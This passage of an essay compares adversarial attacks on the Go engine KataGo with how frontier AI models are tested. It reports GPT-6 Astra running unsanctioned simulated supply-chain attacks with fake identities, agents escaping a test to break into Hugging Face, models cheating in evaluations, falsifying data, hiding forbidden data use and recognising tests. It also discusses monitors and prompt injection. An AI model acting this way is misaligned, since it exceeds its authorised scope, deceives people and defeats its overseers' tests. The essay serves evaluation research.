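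METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, but it based this on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores OpenAI had shared. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but outsiders can't check that claim as easily as they can download KataGo and replay its games.

In Go, a program can enforce the rules, so an engine can't win with an illegal move. The nearest equivalent to rule-breaking was the dispute over the pass-adversary's scoring rules, which did not change KataGo's rating. Sol's ability score, however, changes by a factor of more than 20 depending on how rule-breaking is treated.

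Other models cheat too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its hacking tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model in the analysis attempted to cheat some of the time, and that more capable models did not cheat consistently more or less often. When asked, the models didn't reliably admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI therefore reviews transcripts by hand before publishing ability scores, which takes far more work than scoring a game of Go.

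### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

An ability score can also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of the games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, gives results for two harnesses.

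With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long conversations instead of losing the earlier parts. The table gives four of the six settings for how much Astra reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
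|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 percentage points higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol in July.

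Both of Astra's best scores are valid, but they come from different harnesses. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under equal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure what a model can do with the tools its developer designed for it. Scores from the two are not directly comparable. A widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% from the Provider Adapter against 7.8% for Sol, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

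KataGo's rating also depends on its settings, but it generally rises with the number of visits. Astra's score doesn't rise as consistently with reasoning effort. With the Standard harness, it scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little.

### A hacking test with a clear result

Some ability tests have a result almost as clear as that of a Go match. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences, and gave models the goal of taking administrative control of its research systems. Success meant recovering a specific piece of password data.

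Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, although AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would manage it. GPT-6 Astra won every run it completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol won none. By the formula for a clean record, 12 successes in 12 attempts put GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate above 78% with 95% confidence.

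That figure applies only to the test's conditions, some of which favoured the models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several, including the absence of human defenders and a router misconfiguration that let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards. But more time or human help might have improved the results, which AISI regards as a minimum.

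Success on a test of this kind is solid evidence of what a model can do. It doesn't show whether the model will stay within the limits of its task, because the test rewards the result and gives no credit for stopping short of it.

### AISI's simulated supply-chain attacks

In the summer of 2026, several models went beyond those limits during hacking tests. In the best-known case, in July, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. AISI had its own incident that month during a comparison of two simulated networks, for which it ran seven models 122 times in all. These tests were meant to measure ability, not to provoke unauthorised attacks.

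Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) then searched for the behaviour deliberately in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*. A supply-chain attack puts malicious code into software that the target uses, so that the target installs it. The AISI team wanted to know how often a model would attack an outside software project this way when its task was to break into something else.

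The team used a language model to write 100 scenarios in which many attempts at a hacking task had already failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Another language model, Claude Opus 5, simulated the surrounding computers and people, so no real system was at risk. The team ran each scenario five times. They switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the separate filters OpenAI uses to block harmful hacking, to measure the model's own behaviour.

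Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did, though it was tested on fewer scenarios. Nothing in the prompts suggested such an attack. In some runs, Astra created false identities to deceive the project's developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. Many runs ended while Astra was stuck at an earlier stage, so longer runs might have produced a higher rate.

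The rate also depended heavily on the scenario and the wording of the instructions. In the ten scenarios where Astra had most often gone out of bounds in early tests, it reached the final stage in 26 of 50 runs. When Souly and colleagues added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", this fell to 4 of 49. With so few runs, the true rate with the added sentence could be anywhere from about 2% to 20%.

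In the same ten scenarios, Astra sent at least one request for permission in 82% of runs, while the two older models never sent any. The only possible reply was an automatic message telling it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs Astra treated that message as permission, sometimes after writing in its reasoning that the message was probably automated.

### Whether Astra knew that the attacks were simulated

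The main objection to this result is that Astra may have attacked because it recognised that it was in a simulation. It often reasoned about whether its surroundings were real, found some mistakes in the simulation and occasionally cited them to justify an attack. If it would never attack a target it believed to be real, the 29.2% figure would overstate the danger.

Souly and colleagues give several reasons to take the result seriously anyway. Astra sometimes attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real. It also claimed to have found errors that weren't there, such as when it counted a 64-character code as 63 characters, so its doubts about whether targets were real may have been as much an excuse for the attacks as a cause of them. Attacking an outside project also broke the rules of the task, whether or not the project was real.

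OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs (12%) in an earlier version of the test. AISI then made the simulation more realistic, and the rate was higher in the later version. If Astra had attacked mainly because the simulation looked fake, the rate would probably have fallen. The two versions may differ in other ways too, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

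Chess and Go engines don't raise this problem because they have no information about whether a game is a test. With Astra, the problem affects reassuring results as much as alarming ones. Apollo Research, another outside tester, found that Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 50.6% of samples at maximum reasoning effort. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way.

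### Tests that rank the same two models differently

OpenAI's own tests had suggested that Astra was much better than Sol at staying within limits. The table shows four of these tests alongside AISI's result. Each figure is the share of runs in which the model showed the behavior the testers were looking for.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking a planted target outside the task | 55.4% | 0% |
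| Trying to get round a blocked command | 5% | 0% |
| Working around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Following improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| AISI's simulated supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The developers of the first and last tests both drew on the July incidents. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and planted a second copy of the answer in a nearby system that was not part of the task. Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in more than half of its runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem honestly in 1.3% of its runs.

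In AISI's test, which also gave the model a hacking task it couldn't solve, Astra went out of bounds more than four times as often as Sol. The planted test alone would have suggested that OpenAI had fixed the problem. That test used two particular services inside the test environment, while AISI's scenarios offered the internet and real-sounding software projects. The reason for the reversal is unknown, but Astra's good behaviour in the planted test did not carry over to AISI's. KataGo's first patch likewise stopped the pass-adversary but not the next adversary.

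Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the system card's caveats to say that a rate of zero in the planted test doesn't establish that Astra would respect every limit in real use.

OpenAI's claim that Astra is better behaved overall can still be true. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its own employees' coding tasks with each model and had a monitor flag serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without approval. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times. The replay samples ordinary work, so it resembles a measurement of strength, while AISI's test resembles an adversarial search. Astra can do better on OpenAI's test and worse on AISI's for the same reason that KataGo can beat professionals and lose to a weak program.

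Replaying ordinary work can find failures without anyone designing a trap, but it takes a large sample. Astra's 34 flags amount to about one in 1,600 tasks, so a test of 500 such tasks would have had a 73% chance of finding none. In Apollo's simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, so a test of 100 runs would have had an 84% chance of missing this. Sol falsified data in 36 of the 100 runs Apollo gave it.

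### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the decision to concern that existing safeguards may not be enough for future models.

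This was another failure of behaviour that a high ability score would not have revealed. How hard OpenAI had to look for it is less clear. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before employees can use it, and had begun monitoring all the model's work with software tools. The problem could have surfaced through a deliberate search during testing or through monitoring of ordinary use.

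OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, about two weeks before AISI published the Zero Energy results, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The released version had stricter safeguards than the one AISI had tested. The Zero Energy results show that the newer model is very capable at hacking, but not whether it keeps to its task better than GPT-6.1 did.

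### Model size and resistance to adversarial inputs

Adversarial inputs, which are texts written or computed to make a model fail, are a closer parallel to the attack on KataGo than the failures described above, which occurred without anyone trying to mislead the models. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that the safeguards of every system the institute had tested could still be bypassed in some way, although they were improving.

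*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025) examines whether language models become harder to fool as they grow. The FAR AI study is by Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, including Tom Tseng and Adam Gleave from the Go experiments. They attacked models of many sizes on classification tasks, such as recognising spam, where a wrong answer is easy to identify. Without special training, the larger models were not consistently harder to fool.

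Adversarial training helped, and larger models needed fewer examples of an attack to learn from it, though each example required more computation. Attacks also improved steadily with more computation, and for all the models in the study, extra computation helped attackers more than defenders. The trends suggested that defenders might eventually have the advantage with much larger models, but the study did not test models of that size.

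Astra's results fit the finding that training matters more than size alone. OpenAI attributes Astra's high resistance to its robustness training, in which an automated attacker looks for inputs that defeat the model and the model learns from them. For half the prompts in one set of tests, OpenAI used an attacker that had not supplied training data. This is a better check than rerunning old attacks, as the KataGo retests did.

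The security company Gray Swan tested Astra on prompt injection, in which text in a web page or file is meant to redirect a model working for somebody else. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance that at least one would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks it had already collected, so the result doesn't show how Astra would do against an attacker trained specifically to beat it.

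A persistent attacker can succeed even when the success rate is low. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 8.5% over 15 attempts would mean about 0.6% per attempt, and an attacker with 500 attempts would succeed about 95% of the time. The real success rate over 500 attempts is probably lower, because some scenarios are likely to be much harder to attack than others.

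## How far the comparison with frontier models holds

Testers found failures in Astra that its ability scores had not revealed, much as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo. The Go case also suggests why other failures could stay hidden. The argument concerns alignment, meaning that a model pursues the goals its developers and users intend:

1. Match results verified that the best Go engines are stronger than any human in ordinary play.
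2. Their strength did not make them reliable.
3. Nobody is known to have exploited KataGo's ring weakness until researchers ran a search aimed at KataGo's mistakes.
4. That search needed an exact test of success, a frozen copy of KataGo to query, and trials cheap enough to run in huge numbers.
5. People who judge whether a model is aligned often have no exact test of success.

If all five statements are true, a model could pass every test of ability and still have alignment failures that nobody can reliably search for.

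Wang and colleagues argue for the first three. They conclude that more capable systems aren't always adequately robust, and that attacks learned through training may be an important tool for uncovering hard-to-find weaknesses. The statement about what the search needed is inferred from how they ran their experiment. The statement about alignment comes from *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI, who don't mention Go. Neither paper draws the overall conclusion.

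### What the Go evidence supports

The match results leave little doubt about the engines' strength. KataGo's defeats are a counterexample to the idea that superhuman strength guarantees reliability, but they don't show how often strong systems have such flaws. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, so a successful attack would suggest that many other systems are vulnerable too. But they acknowledge that Go engines may be unusually vulnerable, and recommend trying the attack on strong systems in other games.

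A targeted search did expose the weakness, but a player experimenting with strange shapes might eventually have found it too. Three years without a discovery is weak evidence that no one would have found it in the next ten.

The need for a frozen copy is no obstacle for developers of frontier models, who have copies of their own.

Training the cyclic adversary depended heavily on fast trials that needed no human judge. It took 2,223 GPU-days for about a million games, or a little over three minutes on one GPU per game. If a person had to spend three minutes judging each game, the judging alone would take 50,000 hours, about 28 years of full-time work.

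Those trials were possible because success had an exact test, which a program could apply to every game. The test also had to measure the right thing. When the pass-adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, a commenter on the LessWrong post *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs* argued that this was to KataGo's credit, because it had kept to what human players care about even though that meant losing under the experiment's rules. Wang and colleagues could get past this dispute by forbidding the early pass and running the search again. People can disagree in the same way about whether a model's answer was dishonest, but changing the rules would not settle that disagreement.

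Bowkis and colleagues explain why alignment often lacks an exact test. The most important question is whether a model will do serious harm when it has the chance, and developers can't safely test this directly by giving it that chance. Developers instead rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and someone has to judge how far the results apply to the real situation.

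Sometimes a test shows what a model did but leaves open whether it would do the same outside the test. In AISI's simulated supply-chain attacks, it was clear whether Astra tried to deliver malicious code, but uncertain whether it would do the same to a target it believed to be real.

Developers can have another model judge the transcripts, which makes large numbers of trials practical again. But a search that relies on a fallible judge will also find transcripts that the judge gets wrong. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* (2023), a post by the Go team for the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, raises this problem for training. If a "helper" AI rates the main model's behaviour and has weaknesses like KataGo's, the main model can get higher ratings by exploiting the helper than by doing the task. This is the post's most direct application of the Go result to alignment,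 and the failure doesn't require a human attacker.

### Objections to the argument

Once Wang and colleagues had found the ring weakness, amateurs could see that KataGo was making a terrible mistake. This suggests that people can check systems much stronger than themselves if something draws their attention to the mistake. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) argued more generally that evaluating work is usually easier than producing it. A programmer may struggle to find a bug in a large program, but can often confirm it once someone points out the faulty line and an input that triggers it.

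The ring attack fits Leike's principle well, but the principle helps only with errors that people recognise once they see them. In the endgame problems that Husna and Müller set for KataGo, many losing moves were worth only slightly less than the winning ones, and most players would need the exact solver to tell them apart. Confirming one mistake is also much easier than confirming that there are no others. An amateur can quickly learn to defend against rings, but nobody has been able to certify that a repaired engine will withstand them.

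Another objection is that KataGo was never built to be robust, so we may learn little from its failures about systems that are. Tseng and colleagues saw this as a reason for hope before they tested their repairs. New attackers then beat every repaired engine, and the researchers concluded that superhuman average performance and simple defences can't be relied on to produce robustness, in Go or elsewhere.

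But their experiments cover only simple defences. They think a robust Go engine may be possible with significant design changes, and Wang and colleagues consider it plausible that much more training on attacks would make KataGo impractical to exploit. Li and Huang's poker program, which calculates its own worst-case loss, shows that designing for robustness can work in a small game. Developers already train frontier models against attacks, so those models are closer to the repaired KataGo than to the original.

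Contrived play may also matter little to ordinary users. Wu estimated that large rings arise in fewer than one game in 1,000, and someone reviewing a club game loses nothing if KataGo misjudges positions that never come up in it. The passing weakness lasted for years, and CHAI's post suggests this may be because it didn't affect games against people. Otherwise, somebody might have found and fixed it much sooner.

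How reassuring this is depends on how much people use a system and whether anyone profits from its failures. A model that failed in one conversation in 1,000 would fail 1,000 times a day if it had a million conversations a day. Wang and colleagues mention automated financial trading, where someone who knew of a weakness could trigger it repeatedly for money. Models can also get into strange situations without an attacker, as Astra did while attempting hacking tasks it couldn't complete.

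Go is also only one game, and KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo all follow AlphaZero's training method, so their shared weakness is closer to one piece of evidence than to three. CHAI's post combines the ring attack with DeepMind's separate attack on AlphaZero and concludes that the AlphaZero approach is intrinsically vulnerable. Even if that is right, it may not apply to frontier models, which learn largely from human writing rather than from games against copies of themselves.

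Tseng and colleagues answer that Go ought to be one of the easiest places to achieve robustness. Go engines are further above human level than models in most other fields, and an opponent can attack them only through legal moves. The game is adversarial, so playing well against strange opponents doesn't conflict with playing well against strong ones. The researchers even had a specific attack to defend against, which people can easily explain to novices. They argue that if robustness can't be achieved under these conditions, it will probably be even harder to achieve in open-ended applications.

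The comparison with frontier models is plausible, but the researchers themselves suspect that self-play causes the weakness in Go engines. If they are right, models trained on human writing may not share it. Errors are also harder to recover from in Go, because losing one large group usually decides the game, whereas a model can sometimes correct an error halfway through a long task. The Go result is therefore a good reason to look for hidden failures in frontier models, but only tests of those models can show that the failures exist.

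### What makes frontier models harder or easier to test

A Go player has at most 362 choices on a turn, counting the pass. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>5000</sup> possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, compared with about 10<sup>172</sup> positions in Go. Most of those prompts are nonsense, but that still leaves far more inputs for an attacker to choose from and a defender to cover than in Go.

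A language model may also recognise a test from clues that testers leave by accident. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an automated researcher that reveals a test's purpose to the model by naming a file "scheming_test.py". KataGo's network receives the board, the recent moves and the rules, with nothing to indicate who is playing or why.

In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike reports that Anthropic found a training dataset that made Claude Opus 4.5 much more aware of being tested. After Anthropic removed it, the model was less aware of tests and less misaligned. His best guess is that test awareness has some effect, but a small one compared with the progress Anthropic has measured. He adds that he can't speak for other companies' models, and Apollo Research could not draw a similarly reassuring conclusion about Astra.

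Other differences make frontier models easier to test. Current models' intentions are often explicit in their written reasoning, and even Bowkis and colleagues, who are pessimistic overall, say that this often makes misalignment easy to catch. AISI, for example, could read Astra's reasoning for treating an automatic message as permission. By contrast, Wang and colleagues had to compare numbers inside KataGo's network to investigate its errors, and they still don't know exactly how it misjudges rings.

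Frontier models also respond to instructions, unlike KataGo, which can't be told to watch for rings. Adding one sentence about scope greatly reduced Astra's attacks in AISI's scenarios.

Testers can also question a language model and compare its answers. Fluri and colleagues did this in 2023 with forecasts that nobody could yet mark as right or wrong. For example, the chance that women will hold more than half the seats in the US Senate in 2035 and the chance that they won't must add up to 100%. GPT-4's answers missed this total by more than 20 percentage points for 10.9% of such pairs. In a separate experiment on bail decisions, GPT-3.5 reversed a decision to deny bail in 78 of 1,560 cases after the researchers made the suspect's record worse.

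Fluri and colleagues then told GPT-4 to consider each forecasting question together with its opposite. Large inconsistencies between opposite questions fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but large inconsistencies between reworded versions of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Fluri and colleagues treat this as slight evidence that fixing one kind of inconsistency doesn't necessarily fix others. The models they tested are old, and newer ones may do much better.

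Questioning might also expose lies, if honest answers are easier to keep consistent than dishonest ones. Fluri and colleagues suggest this use but did not test it. Overall, they conclude that inconsistent models can't be trusted with high-stakes decisions.

### The dispute over checking alignment research

AI companies hope that models will do much of the research needed to make later models safe. This can work only if people can tell good alignment research from bad. Capabilities research, which aims to make models more capable, usually gets quick feedback from benchmarks.

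In his 2023 talk, Leike claimed that alignment research, too, is easier to evaluate than to produce. He proposed that people first train an assistant on tasks they can judge alone, then use it to help them judge harder ones, but he acknowledged that it is difficult to know when to trust the assistant. He called chess, by contrast, really easy to evaluate, because anyone can see who won. Fluri and colleagues point out that this holds for whole games but not for a superhuman engine's individual moves.

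Leike also described a way to measure whether assistants help reviewers. Researchers plant a subtle flaw in a real answer and see whether reviewers find it with and without an assistant. In an experiment with summaries, reviewers found more flaws when they had critiques written by a model. The method gives researchers an exact test where none existed, but only for the kinds of flaw they plant. An audience member objected that reviewers might learn to detect signs of tampering instead of the flaw itself.

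By 2026 Leike was more optimistic. *Alignment is not solved* lists several areas where researchers can measure progress, including automated auditing, in which one model tries to provoke misbehaviour and another grades the result. He calls this very imperfect but the best measure available. He also says the hard problem, aligning systems whose actions people no longer understand, remains unsolved. He plans to build a model as good at alignment research as people are, while people can still follow its work, and use it to tackle that problem.

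Bowkis and colleagues think this could go wrong even if the model isn't trying to sabotage anything. They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, where experts may disagree about what counts as a good answer. They worry most about fuzzy tasks where human judgement is systematically wrong. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice, so most of the remaining errors are ones they miss.

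They also warn that many studies can share one mistake. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of clearing an unsafe model. If their errors are independent, all ten will clear it about once in ten million cases. If all ten depend on the same assumption, and that assumption has a 20% chance of being wrong, all ten will clear it 20% of the time.

Go provides an example that Bowkis and colleagues don't use. A player who used KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo to evaluate a ring of stones would have got the same wrong answer from all four.

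*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for Leike's view. Chen, Wen and Kirchner built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and had them reduce ten alignment failures, including deception and flattery, in small open models. For all ten, the top method also improved results on a benchmark that the automated researchers had never seen. Improvements from optimising for only one benchmark did not carry over, a limitation that resembles KataGo's trouble with new kinds of ring.

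Human researchers had submitted ideas for seven of the failures, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on each. That comparison favours the automated researchers, because the people couldn't revise their ideas, while the best automated result came from about 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues also detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some automated researchers resubmitted an unchanged method to get another chance at a higher score, and others hid their use of forbidden data.

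Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because benchmarks can measure them, and contrast them with tasks that are hard to supervise. Their results therefore support Leike on failures that researchers have already defined well, but don't test Bowkis and colleagues' claim about the rest. Leike accepts that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that people can often catch misalignment in current models. The two sides still disagree about whether research that people can follow will be enough to prepare for systems that people can't follow.

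*Alignment is not solved* doesn't mention Go either. The researchers who attacked KataGo connect their work to AI safety themselves, and Fluri and colleagues cite it as an example of failure in superhuman systems. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* draws a lesson about concepts. Its author had been certain that strong engines understood liberties and living groups, two of the few basic ideas in Go, but KataGo had learned something similar that worked in training and failed on ring-shaped groups.

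The essay described two possibilities. KataGo might have one or two bugs that more training would remove, or new exploits might keep appearing however many problems its developers fixed, which would be very worrying. Tseng and colleagues' later results fall between the two. Their attackers kept finding new exploits, but nearly all were variations on the ring.

### Two claims and the tests they need

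Suppose a developer claims that a model solves at least 99% of the integrals set in university exams, and also that it never deceives its users. The two claims need very different tests:

| | Solves 99% of exam integrals | Never deceives its users |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a failure | Differentiating the answer doesn't give back the original function | On one definition, a false statement that the model knows to be false |
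| What detects it | A program | A human or a model that has to infer what the tested model knows |
| What a search could find | Integrals that the model gets wrong | Deceptive conversations, along with honest ones that the judge misreads |
| What the model could do if it recognised the test | Hide its ability | Behave honestly until the test is over |

Integrals can be hard to find but are easy to check. A program can generate any number of new problems and mark the model's answers. If the model solves 300 randomly chosen problems without an error, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate on such problems is below 1%. To test the worst case, the tester could also train an adversary to find integrals the model gets wrong, because the program scores every attempt exactly.

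The claim about deception first requires a definition of deception. Chen and colleagues study cases in which a model under pressure states something it knows to be false. A tester could ask the same question with and without pressure and compare the answers. But a model that lied both times would pass, and so would one that misled people with carefully chosen true statements.

Even with an agreed definition, the judge may miss some cases. If the judge catches a fraction *d* of all deceptions and finds none in *n* conversations, the 95% limit on the true rate *p* becomes

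$$p \lesssim \frac{3}{n \cdot d}$$

With 3,000 conversations and a perfect judge, the limit is 0.1%. If the judge catches only one deception in 20 (*d* = 0.05), the limit rises to 2%. Testers could estimate *d* by planting deceptions, as in Leike's method, but the estimate would apply only to deceptions like the planted ones. The limit holds only if the test conversations resemble real ones and the model behaves the same way in both. No number of clean conversations would prove that the model never deceives, although one confirmed deception would disprove it.

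A developer could support a narrower claim, such as that a particular training method reduces deception on particular tests. Chen and colleagues have such evidence for a small model, Gemma-2-2B. Their best method reduced deception on the benchmarks used to develop the method and in conversations where another model tried to provoke deception. It also worked on a model 4.5 times as large.
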